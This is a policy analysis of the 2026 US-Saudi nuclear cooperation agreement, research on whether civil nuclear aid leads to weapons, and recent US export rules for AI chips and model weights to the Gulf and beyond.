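The administration presents the agreement mainly as a commercial success that also serves security. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises more exports, well-paid American jobs and stronger nonproliferation standards. Westinghouse would probably benefit first. Its AP1000 reactor takes nearly a decade to build and then needs fuel and servicing for decades.

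The security argument depends on Americans being present in the Saudi programme. One contributor to the Columbia collection expects the agreement to bring Saudi Arabia into a "hundred-year hug" of American rules and practices. Americans would train Saudi regulators, help protect nuclear sites and see what the programme was doing. Another contributor argues that the United States would have an effective veto over enrichment and reprocessing, largely because Saudi Arabia would be tied to American companies.

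Bushehr partly supports this view, since inspectors can still visit the one Iranian site where Russian staff work. But Russia kept its place there because it stayed on good terms with the government. The United States lost its position in Iran's programme when the Shah fell, and a similar upheaval in Riyadh could end a partnership expected to last a hundred years long before then.

Supporters have also proposed conditions that the final agreement does not meet. In 2024 Brookings recommended that American companies lead the construction of Saudi reactors and that the Saudis be invited to invest in an enrichment plant in the United States, which could entitle them to part of its output. Under the proposal, Saudi Arabia would accept an Additional Protocol, give up reprocessing, send its used fuel abroad and keep no more uranium gas than it needed. Neither country would pursue enrichment in the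 kingdom for perhaps ten years, and Saudi Arabia would not turn to other suppliers during that time.

The Brookings proposal resembles the reported ten-year wait, but it would end differently. Under the proposal, the two governments would decide together whether to renew the moratorium, so Washington could bargain again while reactor construction and fuel deliveries were still to come. According to press reports, the ten-year wait would leave Riyadh free to go ahead without American agreement once it was over.

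The proposed Saudi stake in an American plant would give the United States the firmest control, because Saudi Arabia could not seize a plant in Ohio or New Mexico. But the Saudis would also have the weakest assurance of fuel, since the United States could withhold it, as France did with Iran's share of Eurodif's output. A supplier that wants to keep the plant at home has to convince its partner that it will deliver fuel even during a dispute.

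### The case against

The Arms Control Association objects mainly that inspectors would look closely at sites the United States already knew about but could not demand access to suspected secret ones, where the danger is greatest. Argentina and Brazil, the two current partners without an Additional Protocol, at least have a regional inspection system.

A contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy collection shows that this weakness depends on the commercial terms. The extra inspections apply only to activities connected with American technology or material, so they will cover most of what matters if American companies supply the whole Saudi programme, but will miss any part supplied by another country. The contributor thinks this gap could be a "fatal flaw". Judging the safeguards therefore requires knowing whether the American suppliers' exclusivity is binding, and the answer may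 be in a classified letter.

The association also fears the precedent. Since 2011, Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines have called for an Additional Protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, before members export enrichment technology. The United States pressed for that rule. If it made an exception, other suppliers could cite it to justify exceptions for their own clients. The Emirates can ask to revisit their ban, and FDD expects similar demands from Turkey and Egypt.

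Lenient terms for Saudi Arabia would also make it harder to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear program. MIT Center for International Studies' *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* describes a tension between using force to stop enrichment in Iran and accepting its spread elsewhere. Iranian negotiators are unlikely to give up enrichment and accept wider inspections when Washington asks for neither from Saudi Arabia, Iran's main regional rival. American officials could answer that Iran broke its safeguards obligations and Saudi Arabia has not, but that probably won't persuade Tehran.

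The commercial benefits are uncertain too. The agreement permits American sales but does not commit Saudi Arabia to buy a reactor. Officials made similar promises about the agreement with India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since 2008. American companies could also lose fuel contracts to a Saudi enrichment plant, along with some of the leverage that comes from deliveries still to come.

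### Would another supplier step in?

Supporters often argue that if the United States refuses to supply Saudi Arabia, Russia or China will do so with fewer conditions. This is plainly true of reactors. Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. Washington would have some say over a South Korean sale because the Korean reactor includes American technology, but it could not stop the others. The value of the best substitute, *A* in the earlier account of leverage, is therefore high.

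Russia and China both had nuclear cooperation arrangements with Saudi Arabia before the American agreement, but neither has supplied enrichment technology. Menton notes that they have shown little interest in transferring it to their clients. Rosatom has a good commercial reason to refuse, since it prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole working lives, and a customer that can make its own fuel is worth less to it.

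Other suppliers have been reluctant as well. Brookings found no known transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country that lacked it, by a government or anyone else, since the Khan network collapsed about 20 years earlier. American pressure is part of the reason, and an American sale would make that pressure harder to sustain.

There are some worrying exceptions. In the 1990s Russian officials considered supplying Iran with a centrifuge plant, and China gave Iran designs for a conversion plant. Pakistan has centrifuges, is close to Saudi Arabia and does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its defence minister said that its nuclear programme "will be made available" to the Saudis if needed, according to AP's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. But the remark seems to have been about military protection, and Pakistan would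 risk severe penalties if it sold an enrichment plant.

The argument that other countries will sell if the United States refuses is therefore a good reason to offer reactors on terms less strict than the Emirati ban, but a poor reason to offer enrichment. Riyadh could still refuse American reactors unless Washington kept enrichment open. Accepting that condition would gain the United States a role in the reactor programme, but Washington could not claim to be forestalling a Russian or Chinese centrifuge plant. How much it should concede for that role depends on how much the Saudis want American reactors and protection. Washington could have tested this by holding out longer on enrichment or the Additional Protocol.

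### The agreement in Congress

The day after announcing the agreement, Trump added a condition that is not in its text, writing that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states began recognising Israel in 2020. Saudi officials have avoided disputing this in public. White House officials still say that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

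On 15 October Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. Zengerle (2026) reported on 1 December, in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, that the senators expected a vote late that week or early the next. Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". The resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, let alone survive a veto.

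By 5 December 2026 no vote result had been reported, and the agreement had not entered into force. The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* gave the latest likely date for the vote, and AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in the month. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the Congress that meets in January may try to attach conditions to American exports. Congress did this with the 1985 agreement with China, letting it stand but making export licences depend on a presidential certification about China's nonproliferation record. Trump could veto such a law, but Saudi Arabia would still have reason to wonder whether the terms it signed would last.

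## What statistical studies find about civil nuclear aid and weapons

Opponents of the Saudi agreement fear that American reactors will move Saudi Arabia closer to a bomb. Supporters expect a country that depends on American suppliers to be easier to restrain. Political scientists have tested both ideas on data from most countries. Their results conflict, largely because researchers define nuclear aid differently.

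### Agreements, sensitive transfers and IAEA aid

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann used the same set of agreements as in his work on suppliers' motives. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. The reasoning is that trained staff and working facilities make a weapons programme cheaper to start, and so more tempting when a threat appears.

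A government that already wants a bomb could also seek nuclear agreements for that reason. Or an enemy shared with the supplier could explain both the agreements and the wish for a bomb, since Fuhrmann found that suppliers are more likely to help states that share their enemies, and having an enemy is a reason to want a bomb. Researchers can control for rivalries and alliances, but they have no direct measure of a government's secret intentions.

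In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated the article with Fuhrmann in the journal that had published it. Kroenig had already published his own study, which defined aid much more narrowly.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only "sensitive" assistance. A country received it if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges did not count. He lists twelve countries that received sensitive assistance, starting with China in 1958.

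Kroenig estimated the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivals, alliances and political system. Sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent, to about eight times as high. The increase was 338 percent among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, and it exceeded 1,200 percent when he compared recipients only with similar countries that had received no such help. A country's own industry mattered even more, raising the chance about thirtyfold.

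These large percentages rest on very few countries. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and of these only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Leaving out each of the three in turn did not change the finding, but the list of recipients is debatable. India is not on it, although *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) traces the plant that separated the plutonium for India's 1974 test partly to American technology. Egypt is on the list because of French help with reprocessing, yet elsewhere in the article Kroenig cites Egypt as an example of a country that suppliers turned away. Correcting both entries would probably make the effect look larger, since India acquired nuclear weapons and Egypt did not.

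Kroenig's finding is not very surprising, because a country that has received an enrichment plant or a bomb design has much less left to do to build a weapon. China's use of Soviet aid fits the finding well. But the finding does not cover ordinary sales of reactors with their fuel, which most civil agreements concern.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the IAEA, which both inspects its members' civil nuclear projects and helps with them. They reported that this aid could also increase the risk of proliferation when it involved the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing. This finding supports Fuhrmann's view that even modest help adds some risk.

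### Power reactors and the start of weapons programmes

In his 2017 article disputing Gilinsky's claim about the quickest route to nuclear weapons, Miller instead asked whether countries that build power reactors seek the bomb more often than countries that don't. He took the dates of weapons programmes from the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a country as pursuing the bomb once it has taken an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision.

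Seventeen countries on Way's list pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun building a power reactor before pursuing weapons. Only Argentina had one running by then, and scholars still disagree about whether it wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries started building power reactors, or inherited them at independence, and never pursued weapons.

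Miller then compared yearly chances, using data from 1954 to 2000 in which each observation is a country-year, or one country in one year. The numbers of weapons programmes in the table follow from his percentages.

| What counts as an energy programme | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17 percent a year (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25 percent a year (14 in 5,606) |
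| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51 percent a year (4 starts in 780 country-years) | 0.20 percent a year (11 in 5,418) |

Countries with operating reactors were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. When countries with reactors under construction are also counted as having an energy programme, those with a programme were more than twice as likely to start one. If energy programmes made no difference, a gap as large as the second would occur by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10), which does not meet the usual standard of one in twenty.

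Countries with power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of controls. In seven, he estimated that energy programmes reduce the odds of starting a weapons programme, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. For reactors in operation or under construction, he estimated 40 percent higher odds after controlling for income and industry. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

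He deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance or treaty membership, which made the test more favourable to the theory he doubted. A power programme may lead to a bomb through foreign training or an enrichment plant, and controlling for those would hide part of the programme's effect.

### Iran and the problem of small numbers

Iran is one of the four weapons programme starts behind the 0.51 percent figure. It counts as having an energy programme because construction at Bushehr began in 1975, but the project was dormant when Iran began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. In Miller's simplest model, an energy programme multiplies the odds of a weapons programme by about 2.7 (p = 0.09). Without Iran, the multiplier falls to about 2.1 (p = 0.26).

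Whether to exclude Iran depends on the question being asked. Iran had no active power programme in the mid-1980s, so it is a poor test of what such programmes do. But it had engineers trained under the Shah, some of whom later worked in its nuclear programme, so it is one of the most relevant countries in the data for a supplier that wants to know what happens to its help after a revolution.

With only 15 starts, Miller cannot rule out a large effect. A rough 95 percent interval for the table's second row runs from about 0.8 to 8 times the odds, and for operating reactors alone from about 0.1 to 5. Both intervals treat every country-year as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, but replies that most of his estimates were small and negative, which is not what one would expect if energy programmes greatly increased the risk.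 His figures are good evidence that power reactors do not usually lead to weapons programmes, but weak evidence that they add no risk.

The small number of weapons programmes is as much a problem for studies that do find an effect. Miller notes that researchers have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation. With so few programmes to explain, some of these predictors probably appear significant by chance. Fuhrmann's collection of agreements is large, but he uses it to explain the same handful of decisions to seek a bomb.

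There is even less evidence on whether energy programmes help countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme while they sought weapons succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the next year. Counting it as having an energy programme raises the success rate for countries with programmes from 44 to 50 percent and lowers the rate for those without from 37.5 to about 29 percent. With other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage for countries with energy programmes mostly disappears or reverses.

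### Why agreements and reactors give different answers

| Study | What counts as aid | What it may lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear agreements | Starting a weapons programme; getting a bomb | Both more likely, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Help with weapons, weapons-grade material, enrichment or reprocessing | Getting a bomb | About eight times as likely in a given year |
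| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Seeking or getting a bomb | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors, built or under construction | Starting a weapons programme; getting a bomb | No significant difference |

In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann looked at different types of agreement and found that nuclear energy agreements were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in those data signed such agreements but never began building a power reactor.

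His list of countries that signed cooperation agreements but did not build nuclear power plants includes Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. According to Way, all five also pursued nuclear weapons at some point. If a country signed its agreement before it pursued weapons, it counts towards a link between aid and weapons in Fuhrmann's study. In Miller's study, it counts as having sought the bomb without an energy programme. The findings of the two studies can therefore differ even if neither contains a mistake.

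Miller also leaves out research reactors, because he is interested in the spread of nuclear electricity. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor, and research reactors caused much of the worry about Taiwan. A country can acquire one, along with trained staff, years before it starts building a power station. By then the government may already have decided about weapons, as France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan had. Miller's results are therefore more useful for judging a power reactor sale to a country with some nuclear experience than for judging early aid like that given under Atoms for Peace.

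To guard against reverse causation, Miller compared each country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next. Neither this lag nor a longer one solves the problem if a government started its energy programme because it was already interested in the bomb. Sweden, for example, set up its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for a weapons programme, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity.

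Suppliers may also keep reactors away from the countries they trust least, which would make energy programmes look safer than they are. Miller found little sign that suppliers do this. The United States and others prevented Libya from getting a power reactor but failed to prevent Iran from getting one, and both countries had already begun weapons programmes.

### What might hold reactor owners back

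Power programmes provide useful skills and material. To explain why more weapons programmes did not follow, Miller argues that two political restraints offset this technical advantage: other governments watch a country with reactors more closely, and sanctions can do it more harm.

To test the first, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. American analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 percent of the assessments of countries with an energy programme, and in 51.5 percent of the others. But they overestimated it in 48.1 percent of the assessments of countries with an energy programme, and in only 15.2 percent of the others. That leaves about 37 percent correct in the first group and 33 percent in the second.

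The reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. Suspicion can still help a supplier that wants to act early, though it also leads to false alarms. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb depended heavily on buying a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. The sample is also biased because governments choose which assessments to declassify.

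Miller also found that, among countries seeking nuclear weapons, those with a nuclear energy programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 8.9 percent for those without one. The difference remained after he allowed for whether a country was an American ally or adversary. Countries with energy programmes therefore came under more pressure, but these figures do not establish that the pressure stopped them.

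He relies on a few historical cases as evidence for the second restraint, the cost of sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country that sought a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply as well as its foreign engineers.

In Sweden, dependence on American supplies grew without anyone making a threat. Its early reactor plans used American heavy water, and using it to make weapons would have violated the spirit of the cooperation agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made better financial sense. These required American fuel and inspections, which made the weapons option harder to use, although the programme had been meant to keep it open. Other factors also discouraged Sweden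 from building weapons, and Miller does not claim that dependence on American fuel was decisive.

In Taiwan, most of the officials at a 1977 meeting on how to answer American demands reportedly said that Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Expected dependence can give a supplier leverage before the first reactor starts. The meeting is better evidence for the role of fuel than the outcome alone is, though it does not separate the effect of fuel from that of American protection. Miller calls Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea easy cases for his argument because all four were American allies or friends.

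The restraints failed in the four countries that built bombs while running energy programmes. France never faced American sanctions. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about weapons. Washington waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important.

Counting only countries that acquired nuclear weapons also misses those that stopped just short. In the data Miller cites, 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He accepts that this outcome is imperfect but considers it much less dangerous than the spread of weapons.

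In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary for policymakers, Miller warned that the restraints could weaken as the United States lost its place in the reactor market. He advised Washington to rebuild its nuclear exports and to stop demanding the Gold Standard, since buyers could go to Russia instead. His statistics compare countries with and without reactors, so they cannot show whether strict or lenient terms of sale worked better.

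### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe looks at the whole nuclear market rather than individual recipients. When many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel that refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and insists on inspections. This is easier when there are few great powers and they are not bitter rivals.

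India benefited from competition among early suppliers. France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it in 1951 and proposed a reactor. British officials worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain handed over the design of India's first research reactor. That July Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. The Indians then kept the Americans unsure whether India had a Soviet deal. In terms of the earlier account of leverage, Bhabha was raising *A*, the value of the best substitute, before any supplier had delivered much. The competition helps explain why the contracts for CIRUS, the reactor behind the 1974 test, included no inspections.

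Gheorghe traced the nuclear market over time by identifying the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when competition was open. Two did so between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up, so the number of nuclear-armed countries stayed the same.

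The pattern fits her theory, but the contrast between the first two periods shrinks if we exclude the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all had the bomb by 1952, when the market was only beginning. Four other countries acquired the bomb in the 22 years to 1974, or one every five and a half years, and two in the next 16, or one every eight. Timing alone also cannot separate the effect of the suppliers' cartel from that of the NPT or the American sanctions laws. The histories of individual buyers are stronger evidence because they show, for example, what India asked for and what sellers offered.

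Gheorghe counts governments' sales of whole plants and leaves out trade in components. A cartel can stop a French company from selling a reprocessing plant but fail to stop the sale of drawings and centrifuge parts like those Iran bought from the Khan network. *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's book on the same theory, lists Iraq among the latecomers that faced suppliers acting together, but Iraq came close to a bomb by other means.

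Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, describes Gheorghe's theory as an explanation at the level of the international system. It predicts how quickly nuclear weapons will spread in a given period, but not which countries will get them. Gheorghe expects the spread to speed up again as the world moves towards several rival great powers. Her data cannot be used to test this because they cover only 1945 to 2014, and she classes every year in that period as having one or two great powers.

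### Did aid buy political influence?

Fuhrmann, Kroenig, Miller, and Brown and Kaplow all ask whether a recipient sought or acquired a bomb, and Gheorghe counts how many countries did. None of them measures whether nuclear aid brought lasting political influence, so a recipient that never wanted nuclear weapons but abandoned its supplier after a revolution would look like a success in all of these studies.

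Miller comes closest, because his histories describe suppliers getting recipients to change course. But they cover only one kind of demand, to stay away from nuclear weapons, and mostly countries that remained American partners. He also cites research suggesting that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants gain bargaining power. If so, some nuclear aid may have given the recipient more influence over the supplier.

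To measure political influence directly, researchers would need to compare the behavior of aid recipients with that of similar countries without aid, such as their votes at the United Nations or support for sanctions. Because suppliers tend to choose friendly countries, researchers could combine Fuhrmann's data on agreements with Miller's data on reactors, and compare countries that signed agreements and built reactors with those that signed but never built. Suppliers initially accepted both groups, though the groups may have differed in wealth or stability. The hardest part would be finding enough cases, since few countries have changed sides while depending on a foreign supplier for their reactors.

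## The terms on which AI chips and models now go abroad

American exports of AI technology have no equivalent of a Section 123 agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of dual-use goods, sets the terms through regulations and individual licences and can change them quickly. Since January 2025 it has announced worldwide limits on AI chips, dropped them before companies had to comply, freed the United Arab Emirates from most of the restrictions that remained, and tightened the rules for five other countries.

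### Chips, services and weights

A partner can buy the chips. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of these specialised processors in data centres, and Nvidia makes most of them. Engineers call their processing power compute. The owner decides who uses the chips, subject to any promises made to the seller.

A partner can also pay an American company for computing time or for access to a model the company runs. The data centre may be in the partner's territory, but the company controls the machines and can close the customer's account.

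A partner can also obtain the model itself. A model's weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights. The leading American laboratories keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but a company that runs such a model in a foreign data centre normally has to put a copy there.

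American export law long dealt almost entirely with chips and had no separate control on model weights. BIS held in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

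### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration encouraged some AI projects in the Gulf while restricting others. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, a year after extending chip controls. In October 2024 BIS created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), operators might have to give details of their customers and security, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure".

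In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen close allies and partners could import chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, could each import only about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though approved companies could import more.

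The diffusion rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to export them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. At typical efficiency, 50,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about two months. A country that imported all the chips its cap allowed could therefore have trained a model as large as those the United States would normally refuse to export to it.

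Chip companies and partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

### The Gulf deals and the first licences

President Trump was on his way to the Gulf when Commerce made the announcement. During the trip, the Emirates agreed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and could in return buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Council on Foreign Relations put the potential total for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia at more than a million chips. The governments did not disclose important terms. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins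 and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used America's "considerable leverage" in AI to reduce the risks.

After the diffusion rule was withdrawn, older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The first licences for the Emirates covered only chips that American companies would operate there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

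The companies had wanted far more chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) that G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. Commerce attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and reportedly held off until the Emirates made progress on their investment pledges. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch. Washington was bargaining before delivery, as it had with the Shah, though this time partly for investment.

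The administration also wanted to expand AI exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the chosen packages with loans and diplomacy. The companies must still follow the export rules, so the programme promotes sales without setting the terms on which a partner may use what it buys.

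### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest American nuclear terms in 2009. On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved it into the export category of America's close allies in Europe and Asia, which gives it the loosest AI terms in its region. No other Middle Eastern country has that status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

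The new status does not cover every buyer in the country. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those that may import advanced chips without a licence:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips | Licence exception for some military and dual-use goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
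| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No expiry date |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless Commerce approves the company | Only with approval | Commerce decides within 30 days of a request |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient may buy. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

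In explaining its reasons, Commerce said the Emirates had worked with the United States against Iran and its allied militias for decades, and had played "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. It added that they were America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. Commerce also praised their export controls and noted that it keeps an export control officer in the country.

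The rule's only requirement is that G42 and Core42 become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for fresh approval. It places no new obligations on the Emirati government and does not define a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more legal power over it.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find it hard to see what the United States gained. They saw no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. G42 can now build some of the world's largest data centres without the security conditions attached to its earlier licences, despite its reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Washington also lost some of its ability to see whether foreign hackers could steal model weights from Emirati data centres. Other governments in the region will probably ask for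 the same treatment.

They also point to a conflict of interest. Before the November 2025 licences, the Emirati national security adviser, who owns G42 with other royals, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company. The families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, had founded the company. The timing does not prove that the investment affected either decision.

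The war also weakens the commercial case for building data centres in the Gulf. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when Just Security published the article. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. If the war adds six months to the wait in the Emirates, raises construction costs there (excluding computing equipment) by a tenth and requires extra insurance, building in the United States becomes the better investment.

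The administration can answer that wartime help deserves a reward, and that a partner building its AI industry on American chips is less likely to turn to Chinese ones. But the Emirates received their reward without a quantity limit, so Commerce no longer has a regular occasion to ask the Emirati government for more. Its main remaining chance to do so is G42's deadline in April.

### The November 2026 rule

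Chinese companies could get American compute abroad in two ways. They could legally rent it from a data centre in another country, or smugglers could ship chips to such a country and then send them on to China. BIS addressed both problems in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. (The title of the press release refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.)

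Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

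BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds up the compute of data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train a large model but could be enough to run many copies of a smaller one.

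The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Commerce threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status for any country that tolerates evasion.

Concerns about smuggling had become a political scandal that month. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under American scrutiny, and says some of the chips may have reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a Megaspeed associate. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip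 loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week later. According to PBS News, Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips did appear to be happening, but said the company had complied with export controls.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS, according to the bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. Partners may therefore find it hard to tell which part of the American government will set their terms next year.

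The November rule partly addresses a criticism of the July one. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that ending the Emirati licences also ended the licences' limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres. But the July rule kept general restrictions on end use, which now include BIS's new control on remote access. G42 should therefore need a licence to sell large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, though Washington still has less information than before about whether it makes such sales.

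### Who controls the weights?

No current American export rule deals specifically with model weights. The November rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on weights, which BIS had never enforced. General restrictions, such as those on exports to embargoed countries and to military or weapons programmes, still apply to unpublished weights. An American company doesn't need a special licence for the weights when it puts its best model in an allied country's data centre.

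In practice, the laboratories decide who gets access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers' access from unsupported places. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's rule was stricter than the export rules then in force, which allowed a Chinese-owned company to rent computing power abroad.

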